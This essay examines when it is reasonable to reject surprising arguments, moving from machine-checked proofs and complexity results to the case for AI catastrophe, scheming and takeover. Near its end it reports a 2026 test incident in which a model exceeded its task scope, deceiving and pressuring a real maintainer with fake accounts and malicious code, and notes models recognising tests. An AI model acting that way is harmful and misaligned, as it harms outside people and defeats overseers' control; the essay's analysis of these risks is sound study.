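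In 1942, Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Someone who laughed at this would have been right, but would have had no good reason for her confidence, so physicists could not have relied on it. The calculation gave them a reason, though it could have been wrong, as the designers' forecast for the Castle Bravo test later was.

There was nothing comparable to calculate in Bertrand Russell's argument about nuclear war. In "The Future of Man", published in *The Atlantic* in March 1951 (a version had appeared in his *Unpopular Essays* the year before), he wrote that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, the survivors of a catastrophic war would return to barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly of major weapons would unite the world. He did not claim to know which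 was most likely, but he insisted that the system of independent states could not continue, because states with such weapons would sooner or later use them.

None of the three outcomes had come about by the end of the century. Survival alone is weak evidence against Russell, since nobody would have been left to notice extinction. But people could have noticed barbarism or a world government, and neither came about. His list left out an armed peace between rival states that lasted for decades. This was not unforeseeable, since the strategist Bernard Brodie had already written in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would from then on be to avert wars.

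A reader in 1951 could therefore have reasonably rejected Russell's conclusion by asking whether his three outcomes were the only ones possible. But she would have been wrong to also conclude that nuclear war was unlikely. Russell's argument fails if there was a fourth possibility, even if the world only narrowly reached it, and the world may have come very close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

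### What a machine-checked proof settles

In most of these disputes people could doubt the steps of an argument as well as its premises. A computer can now remove nearly all doubt about the steps of a mathematical proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) describes how quickly AI has sped up this checking. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pile of oranges. After years of work the referees said that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof so that a computer could check it, which took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

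A proof checker misses almost no faulty steps, so a proof that passes can justify believing a conclusion that seemed very unlikely beforehand. The checker may still contain a bug, and developers found a serious one in Lean in 2026. The more common problem is that the computer checks a formal statement, and someone has to make sure that it matches the intended claim.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would not accept any proof of it, so this kind of mistake comes to light when somebody tries to prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. For instance, if a definition accidentally describes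 something that cannot exist, every claim about all such things is true, and a computer will correctly accept an uninformative proof.

Checking the statement of a formally proved theorem can take a lot of work. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, uses about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. As of November 2026, Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked all the definitions of the most irregular groups in the catalogue. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong catalogue probably could not be proved complete.

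Code published with a paper may also prove less than the paper does. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 included formal code for 290 theorems. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

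Even when the formal statement is right, the written argument may be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and finds that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI that has to produce code the checker accepts may change or replace a step that does not work. The theorem is then true, but a reader who trusts the written proof may learn a faulty argument for it.

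### When expectation lost to proof

In the 3SUM problem, you have n numbers and want to know whether any three of them add up to 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, you want the shortest route between every pair of n places, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of research had made both methods slightly faster, but nobody had lowered either exponent. Computer scientists strongly expected that nobody ever would, and they called these expectations the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses.

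The evidence for these hypotheses included more than failed attempts to find faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. Researchers had shown that a faster method for any of a large number of other problems would give a faster method for 3SUM or for shortest paths, so the failure to find one for any of those problems seemed to support the hypotheses too. Researchers had also proved that no method of certain restricted kinds could do better. One related problem, about finding triangles in networks, had come to seem among the most reliably hard.

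*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses. Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², even before counting the extra work that such formulas leave out. The result disproves the exact claims about exponents, but so far it barely affects the belief that 3SUM takes about n² steps in practice.

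The new method solves a version of the triangle problem, and known connections between the problems extend the improvement to the others. It modifies a 1982 algorithm for multiplying tables of numbers so that it skips work needed only for unwanted entries. Researchers had thought this kind of multiplication was useful only when they wanted most of the entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas before, starting from different algebraic identities, without success. The proofs about restricted methods did not apply because the new method is not one of the kinds they cover.

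Weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a different fast algorithm for 3SUM on whole numbers. It needs only simple subtraction tricks and takes about five pages, so experts had been missing a fairly easy solution. Their failures were weaker evidence than they had seemed, probably because people kept trying related ideas. The connections between problems had also made the evidence look more varied than it was. Fischer (2026) points out in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that those connections are still correct, but many conclusions about how hard other problems are have become "vacuous".

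This does not mean that experts had been unreasonable. If a stranger had sent an expert an unchecked manuscript claiming a fast algorithm for 3SUM in September 2026, the expert would have been right to expect a mistake. Once Lean had accepted the proof and people had confirmed what it stated, there were no longer grounds to expect one.

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is a less clear defeat for expert opinion. It concerns the four-dimensional sphere, which is like the surface of an ordinary sphere but with two more dimensions. Two spaces match continuously if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing, and smoothly if this can also be done without creating kinks or other points where the rate of change breaks down. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. An internal OpenAI model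 disproved it in December 2026.

But many experts had expected this. *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture* (Freedman, Gompf and colleagues, 2009) reported that researchers tended to think the conjecture false, for three reasons. Mathematicians knew that many other four-dimensional spaces have several smooth versions. They had many candidate counterexamples and had eliminated only a few. And the best general tool for proving that two spaces match smoothly fails in four dimensions.

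Freedman and colleagues spent 766 hours of computer time testing one candidate and found no difference from the ordinary sphere. Six days after they first posted their paper, Selman Akbulut proved that every candidate in the family they had prepared to test was an ordinary sphere. Freedman's group then considered the conjecture more plausible. This was reasonable, but the family was only one source of candidates, and eliminating it provided little evidence about the rest.

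Experts' expectations about method fared worse. Freedman and colleagues thought that the established tools of gauge theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of physics, were ill suited to the problem, and they hoped for more from a newer tool called Khovanov homology. OpenAI's lead manuscript does use Khovanov homology. But according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the proof that Lean accepted instead counts "monopoles", which belong to gauge theory. That proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but it does not cover the manuscripts' further claim that there are infinitely many.

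The Khovanov argument has no formal proof yet. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted that it builds on ideas Morrison had helped to develop, and joked that without a Lean proof it might be nonsense. The joke is fair, because the argument could be unsound even though a separate Lean proof has established its conclusion, that the conjecture is false.

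OpenAI's October release shows why people still want proofs checked. A day after posting the 722 manuscripts, the company withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Asking whether the conclusions were plausible would not have revealed that error. None of the three came with Lean code. About 400 of the 722 manuscripts had none, so the withdrawals are a little under 1% of those, counting only errors found so far.

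### Why these cases give no success rate

The cases above don't show how often people are right to reject an argument for its conclusion. People remember mistaken rejections because they make better stories than correct ones, which are mostly dull. For example, the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected more than a hundred supposed solutions to the problem of whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in his field, and hardly anyone could name one of the people whose proofs failed.

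Suppose experts reject 1,000 astonishing arguments, and 990 of the conclusions are false and 10 are true. Historians later retell 8 of the 10 mistaken rejections and only 4 of the 990 correct ones. Two thirds of the rejections in the history books would then be mistaken, compared with 1% of all the rejections.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because we still count experts as right if they wrongly rejected an argument and nobody has noticed. Saccheri would have counted as a success until 1829. Measuring the success rate would require a complete set of arguments, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and a record of who disbelieved each one and why. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are such a set, but nobody seems to have recorded what experts thought of each conclusion before checking the proof.

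### What the good rejections had in common

Comparing the reasons for rejection in these cases suggests a fairly good test of them, which is whether someone would have noticed by now if the conclusion were true. If neutrinos of every energy travelled as fast as OPERA's seemed to, those from the supernova of 1987 would not have arrived within hours of its light, as they did. If the ability to foresee random events were at all general, casinos would probably have noticed. But in 1935 nobody could have seen a star that had collapsed to a few kilometres, so the lack of sightings was no evidence against Chandrasekhar's conclusion. Nor had anyone drawn lines long enough to test Saccheri's theorems. The experts on 3SUM thought that somebody would have found a faster method if one existed, but they overestimated how widely they had searched.

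It also matters where a hidden flaw could be. OPERA's result depended on a long chain of clocks, cables and receivers, and Bem's on many choices about data, so a sceptic could see many possible sources of error without identifying the actual one. Chandrasekhar's calculation was short, and other physicists could repeat it. Eddington could deny its conclusion only by giving up a formula that they had good reason to accept, and his only strong reason for giving it up was the conclusion itself. But a short argument can still contain a hidden flaw. Russell's was shorter still, and its flaw was in a list of possibilities that no calculation could show to be complete.

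Finally, some people who disbelieved a conclusion tested it or helped others test it. Whatever Poisson thought of the bright spot, he described it precisely enough for Arago to look for it, and the dispute soon ended. Bem's critics repeated his experiments with an analysis fixed in advance. Eddington, by contrast, proposed no observation that could have shown him wrong.

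## How should abstract arguments for AI catastrophe be weighed?

Russell's prediction about nuclear weapons failed because he left a possibility off his list. People who predict an AI catastrophe could make a similar mistake because they reason about machines that nobody has built yet. Many listeners find no flaw in their argument but still cannot believe it. Whether they may reject it depends on which premises they have evidence against, so it helps to list the premises.

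### The premises

Most versions of the argument run roughly as follows:

1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals and are better than people at planning how to achieve them. (Empirical)
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want, and their makers will not notice or correct this in time. (Empirical)
3. For most goals, an agent can achieve more if it has more money, computers and influence, and if nobody can switch it off. (Mostly conceptual)
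4. The goals in line 2 will be of this kind, and the systems will act on them. (Empirical)
5. So some of these systems will try to gain power and escape human control. (From 2, 3 and 4)
6. They will succeed, and people will never regain control. (Empirical)

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips illustrates line 3. It can make more of them if it owns more factories, and none if someone turns it off. People often leave out line 4, but the argument is invalid without it, because the goals that real training produces might not be among the "most goals" of line 3. Another conceptual claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. It counters the view that a very intelligent machine would have to be kind, but it shows only that line 2 could be true.

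Sceptics lay out the case in much the same way. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk that reconstructs the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, starts from the premise that thinking minds exist, which nobody disputes. The dispute is about the empirical premises, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on them in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability, given the claims above it |
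|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
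| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The last claim is a value judgement, and the others are mainly empirical. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so Carlsmith could multiply the probabilities to get about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are close to certain that superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone if it were built. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers train AI systems without being able to choose what the systems end up wanting, and that the resulting preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They also argue that engineers can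 test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, yet the methods must work the first time on a system that could.

The book's claim assumes that someone builds the machine, while Carlsmith's 5% allows for the chance that nobody does. If we grant his first two claims, the probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be because the systems he considers need not be superintelligent. The rest is a disagreement about what training produces and whether people could recover from mistakes.

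### Does splitting the case make it look too weak?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method makes catastrophe look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky had earlier called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he first seemed, so the later probabilities should have been much higher. People are also reluctant to give any single step a probability of 95%, and a list of steps can leave out other routes to the same result.

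A reader can check for this by splitting the opposite outcome into steps too. Suppose she thinks that people will still be in control in 2070 only if researchers learn to give AI the goals they intend, every leading company uses the method, and governments stop everyone else from building AI without it. If she gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it, continued control looks only 22% likely. If she has also accepted Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe, her two probabilities add up to 27%, when they should add up to about 100%. As with Drescher's table, the mismatch shows that there is a mistake but not where it is. The second list is a likely source here, because it omits the possibilities that nobody builds such systems by 2070 or that they turn out to be easy to control.

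People who think the high estimates are too high also distrust long chains of argument. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, considers the risk important but distrusts figures such as 80% by 2070. Each step uses concepts that fit real systems imperfectly, and he thinks the uncertainty grows with each step. His warning against near-certainty is compatible with Soares's warning against very low figures, but neither establishes the right number. A critic of Carlsmith's 5% still has to say which of the six probabilities is too low.

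### Turning ridicule into an argument

Most people who dismiss AI catastrophe call it ridiculous or science fiction and never discuss the premises. In *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* (2023), Christopher King looks for good reasons that might lie behind this reaction. King imagines a sceptic, Bob, listening to Alice, who has a strong technical case for the danger.

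Bob's main reason is a trend that extinction would end. For about 12,000 years people have produced more and more of what they want, despite wars and plagues, and the growth follows a straight line on a suitable graph. This evidence doesn't depend on Alice's argument, but it is only weak evidence against her conclusion. As with the colliders, nobody alive could have a record that included human extinction. The graph also measures production, which might continue to grow without humans if machines produced things for other machines. King notes that the formula behind the line stops giving predictions in 2047, so Bob can't rely on it to show that the following decades will be normal.

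Bob's second reason is that clever theories often fail in unexpected ways. King takes Yudkowsky's theory to imply a risk of about 99%, but lowers this to about 60% because past theories have failed. The 60% consists of a 20% chance that the theory is right and a 40% chance that it is wrong but catastrophe happens for some other reason, so King assumes a 50% chance of catastrophe if the theory is wrong. Bob, who trusts the trend, might put that chance at 1%. But if he gave the theory the same 20% chance of being right, his total would still be about 21%. To get below 1%, he must be more than 99% sure that the theory is wrong, and the fact that theories often fail cannot justify that much confidence.

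Learning that an idea appears in science fiction can be a reason to trust it less, but not to dismiss it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas are good, and that 200 of the 1,000 appear in science fiction, 20 of them good and 180 bad. Bob hears of every idea that is good or appears in science fiction, and no others. He therefore hears of 280 ideas, of which 100, or 36%, are good. Only 10% of the ideas in science fiction are good, so learning that an idea appears there should make him trust it less. But 10% of all 1,000 ideas are good too, so he has no reason to think the idea worse than average. Science fiction explains why he has heard of it, so his having heard of it no longer counts in its favour. He still has no reason to ignore the idea if he also hears it from researchers who did not get it from science fiction.

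Finally, Bob suspects Alice's motives, since she would gain donations and status if he believed her. That is a fair reason for caution, but people who build or sell AI have at least as much to gain if he doesn't believe her.

One reader told King that such rules of thumb help people decide whether to look into a subject, but that once they have looked, they should rely mostly on what they found. King replied that Marxist arguments for the collapse of capitalism were probably very convincing too. That example is a good reason to hold arguments of this kind to a higher standard, as long as Bob counts the record of failed predictions only once. King still judged the arguments for catastrophe to be at least as strong as the reaction against them.

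### Insiders and outsiders

The economist Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008. In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he describes what usually happens when a small group adopts an unlikely view, such as that the American government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001. The insiders develop special terms and detailed arguments. Outsiders ask only whether the basic idea is plausible, and the insiders complain that nobody engages with the details.

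*Is my view contrarian?* quotes Hanson's advice that neutral outsiders should give most contrarian views a lower probability than standard ones, though perhaps one high enough to justify looking further. He advises contrarians who want a higher probability to point to signs of reliability that an outsider can check. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would also like believers in the risk to say how many of the people who agree with them do so for the same reasons. This matters because if ten people reach the same conclusion from ten incompatible theories, at most one of the theories is correct, as with the writers on Noah's flood whom Alexander describes.

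Sempere adds that people do not come across arguments at random. Someone already worried about AI probably looked for arguments and passed on the best ones. The same selection occurs when an advocate devises 20 arguments and publishes one.

Hanson's own reasons for disbelief concern a particular premise. Reviewing Bostrom's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepted that machines might eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but not that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could become strong enough within weeks to take over the world. He argued that everyone else is also trying to innovate, and that intelligence consists of many separate skills that someone has to improve one by one. He compared the idea to a medieval blacksmith who forges "industry" in his workshop and then commands the town to bow down before it. He puts the chance that such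 a sudden takeover ends the world at less than 1%.

Hanson's objection is a good example of conclusion-based rejection, because he draws on the history of economic growth and says which step he disbelieves. Events so far partly support him, since no AI company has left all its rivals far behind. But his objection applies to only one version of line 6. In Carlsmith's version, many systems from different companies could gain power over several years. Hanson also expects the future to look different from the past. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that, if past trends continue, the world economy may start doubling every few months within a few centuries. He told Hanania that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth. He also wrote in his review that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow.

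Some insiders have supplied the detailed objections that Hanson said outsiders rarely give. Quintin Pope, who works on making AI systems do what people intend (AI alignment), answered one of Yudkowsky's interviews claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope rejected Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, but his own estimate of about 5% is still much too high for Bob.

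### Could any evidence count against it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. The paper points out that millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that weren't in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendliness is poor evidence of what the chatbots want. Barnett and his co-authors say that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

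The two cases differ in their likelihood ratios. Poisoners are rare, and nobody has spent months rewarding the colleague for looking generous. A chatbot trained that way would probably act friendly whatever its goals were, if it could learn what its trainers rewarded. Its everyday friendliness is therefore only slight evidence against line 2. But it is not evidence for line 2 either, and the cookie example shows that someone who suspects hidden motives needs a positive reason.

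Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of AI misbehaviour as evidence for their theory of "alien drives", which they say predicts such behaviour. Their examples include models that blackmailed people in tests, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". If the theory does predict this behaviour, its absence would have counted against the theory. Suppose their theory gave a 90% chance that testers would have found such behaviour by now, and a rival theory gave 60%. Finding it multiplies the odds of their theory over the rival by 1.5, whereas finding none would have divided those odds by 4.

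Barnett and colleagues object that the six kinds of misbehaviour are human faults, since Hitler was human and people blackmail and cheat. This is a good objection to the claim that AI drives are alien, but a weaker one to the argument for catastrophe, because line 2 requires only that an AI's goals differ from what people want. One reader commented that a single human with the powers of a superintelligence would also be dangerous.

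Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case against line 6. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail with AI because there is a gap between systems too weak to kill us and systems that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard for anyone to shut down, but it could not take over the world. AI systems will probably pass through a similar stage, in which people can watch them misbehave and correct them. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and patching faults. Whether this continues depends on whether stronger systems have faults like those of weaker ones. If a system learns to hide its faults only when it is very capable, years of successful patching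 will be little evidence of how it will behave.

Another possible reply is that ordinary scientific methods may be unable to test some true hypotheses about extinction. Vojtěch Kovařík and two co-authors argued for this possibility in *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024). They examined the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, and took no position on whether it is true. They identified several requirements a formal model must meet before its results could bear on the arguments for the hypothesis, each of which seems to make the model considerably more complicated. A model simple enough to analyse might therefore show no danger only because it leaves out whatever would cause it. Researchers couldn't confirm the hypothesis with a full-scale experiment either, because everyone would die if it were true.

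Kovařík's argument shows that a lack of tests is a poor reason to call the hypothesis false. The argument gives no reason to think the hypothesis is true, because many false hypotheses would be just as hard to test. People therefore have to judge the conclusion by the premises they can test.

### Does counting possible minds prove too much?

Lines 2 and 4 need some reason to expect training to produce dangerous goals. One common reason is that so many possible goals are dangerous. Yudkowsky has long stressed that the space of possible minds is vast and that human minds occupy only a small part of it.

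Carlsmith examined a more exact version of this argument in a 2023 report on scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Developers intend only a few goals, but a model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme. There are therefore more possible schemers than models with the intended goals, which makes training more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

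In 2024 Nora Belrose and Pope applied the same form of argument to a different question:

1. A neural network must compute a fairly specific function to give correct answers on examples it has never seen.
2. A network that has only memorised its training examples can do almost anything on new ones.
3. So there are many more networks that memorise than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things being equal, training should produce a network that merely memorises.

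Line 4 is false, because trained networks usually do well on new examples. Yet the bad solutions do exist, since researchers have trained ordinary networks to memorise pictures with random labels. So the form of the argument proves too much.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges attributes the mistake to assuming that training picks a network at random. Creationists make the same assumption about evolution when they calculate the odds of a working protein forming by chance. The protein that lets the eye detect green is very unlikely to form from scratch, but it is about 96% similar to the one that detects red, so evolution needed few changes to produce it. Training likewise starts from existing systems and from data that people produced. In reply to Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of minds, Pope cites an experiment in which researchers successfully trained a network with nearly 30 million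 adjustable numbers by changing them along only 40 directions. Training may be able to reach only a tiny part of the space of possible networks.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the counting argument by replying that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, and far more settings of those numbers produce simple functions than complicated ones. Counting settings would therefore correctly predict that networks generalise. It remains unclear whether a schemer is simple in this sense, and counting goals can't settle that question.

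Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser argument. If a model could become a schemer in many ways, and nobody has a good reason to think that training avoids them all, people should take the possibility seriously. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced models trained by ordinary methods. The looser argument does not depend on the claim that numbers alone make schemers likely, so the example of memorising networks does not refute it.

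Tests are also better at exposing memorisation than scheming. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones, so researchers notice and discard it, whereas a schemer passes its tests on purpose. The success of neural networks on new examples shows that training finds systems that perform well, but it doesn't show whether those systems are schemers or honest models, since both would perform well.

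Belrose and Pope therefore defeated the strict argument from numbers, but this leaves line 4 unsupported rather than false. They also suggested that the probability of schemers arising on their own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their comparison cannot justify that figure, just as the scientist's joke about twin stars did not show that the number of stars is odd. To support it, they had to rely on other arguments, about how training shapes goals.

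Gyges extends the objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose phrase "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense mainly as a comparison between a huge set of bad outcomes and a tiny set of good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue by analogy with evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who want ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing a person learns in her lifetime, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up among people who all condemn lending at interest, and who predictably comes to condemn it too. That comparison makes line 2 less likely than the evolution analogy suggests, but not negligibly so, since upbringing fails fairly often.

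### Where the low estimates come from

The most useful test of the rejections in mathematics and science was whether someone would have noticed by now if the conclusion were true. For AI catastrophe, no one would have noticed yet, because the argument is about systems more capable than any that exist, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence against it. A person who finds the conclusion incredible needs other grounds for rejecting it, possibly the judgement of good forecasters.

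The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters, who have outstanding records on short-term questions, and experts on various threats. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

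A later project with 22 participants spent longer on the disagreement. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving about 40% and the sceptics about 30%. The sceptics mostly doubted that a catastrophe would happen so soon, and evidently did not find the basic idea absurd.

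By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, and they were about equally accurate across all the questions.

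Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is such a problem, in November 2026.

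Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the same forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%. Todd appears to have overestimated AI revenue, and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

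These errors undermine confident doubts about line 1, but the superforecasters' low estimate came mainly from doubts about the later premises. In 2022 the median superforecaster already thought it about 75% likely that AI with general human-level abilities would exist by 2100. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would increase their 0.38% estimate only to about 0.5%. Faster progress also affects the later premises, since it leaves less time to find and correct dangerous goals, but we can't tell from the benchmark scores by how much.

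Readers also can't settle the matter by trusting whoever forecast best. In the tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. A method that scores well on ordinary questions by expecting no upheaval is poor evidence about whether one is coming.

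The superforecasters' judgement still deserves some weight, because they had heard the arguments and had reasons to be accurate. But if a superforecaster's 0.38% rests mainly on the long record of human survival, Bob should not count that record again as expert opinion, because his prior already includes it. Evidence against particular premises, such as Hanson's history of innovation or the record of engineers correcting faults in language models, is more independent of that prior. This evidence makes near-certainty of catastrophe unreasonable, but it is much weaker than the evidence that neutrinos do not travel faster than light, so it cannot support a probability of catastrophe low enough to safely treat as zero.

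### What the incident of July 2026 adds

Direct evidence about how capable AI systems behave has begun to arrive. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case the model instead targeted a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody came to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

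The testers deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models, so nine in 43 is no guide to how often such things happen in ordinary use.

The incident supports lines 3 to 5 of the case. A system with an assigned goal used deception and tried to gain unauthorised access because this would help it achieve that goal. Anyone who thought that training reliably teaches models to respect limits should now be less sure. The evidence for line 2 is weaker, because the model was apparently pursuing the task its testers had set, and nothing suggests that it sought power for some purpose of its own. The incident even slightly supports Barnett and colleagues on line 6, since people detected the behaviour, investigated it and tightened their procedures. But it provides almost no evidence about whether they could have done so with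 a far more capable system.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could be excused for thinking the maintainer was part of the simulation. They replayed the situation in a simulated environment. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

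Newer Claude models attacked less often, as Barnett and colleagues would expect if developers can correct faults as they appear. But those models also said more often that they were being tested, as someone who fears scheming would expect. Both sides could learn more from the next experiment if each predicted beforehand how a model will behave when it cannot tell the test from real work.

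## What do impossibility theorems show about AI and its safety?

Tests of today's models cannot settle whether far more capable systems would be dangerous, so some people look for a theorem that would settle it in advance. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, lists many candidates, several of which build on the work of Gödel and Turing. Some people conclude from such theorems that no machine will ever match human intelligence, so machines cannot take over the world. Others conclude that nobody can ever show that an AI system is safe.

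### Is human-level AI impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, defend the reassuring conclusion. They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer could run. According to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith thinks that overcoming this barrier would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023) quotes the book's summary, which concludes that machines cannot become more powerful than humans or "will" a takeover. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith dismiss the fear that people are building the tools of their own destruction as "extreme hyperboly".

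Even if nobody can model a brain, engineers may find another way to produce its abilities, as they built aeroplanes without modelling birds. A machine could also be dangerous without matching people at everything. The model that attacked a real software project in July 2026 needed only skill at programming and deception.

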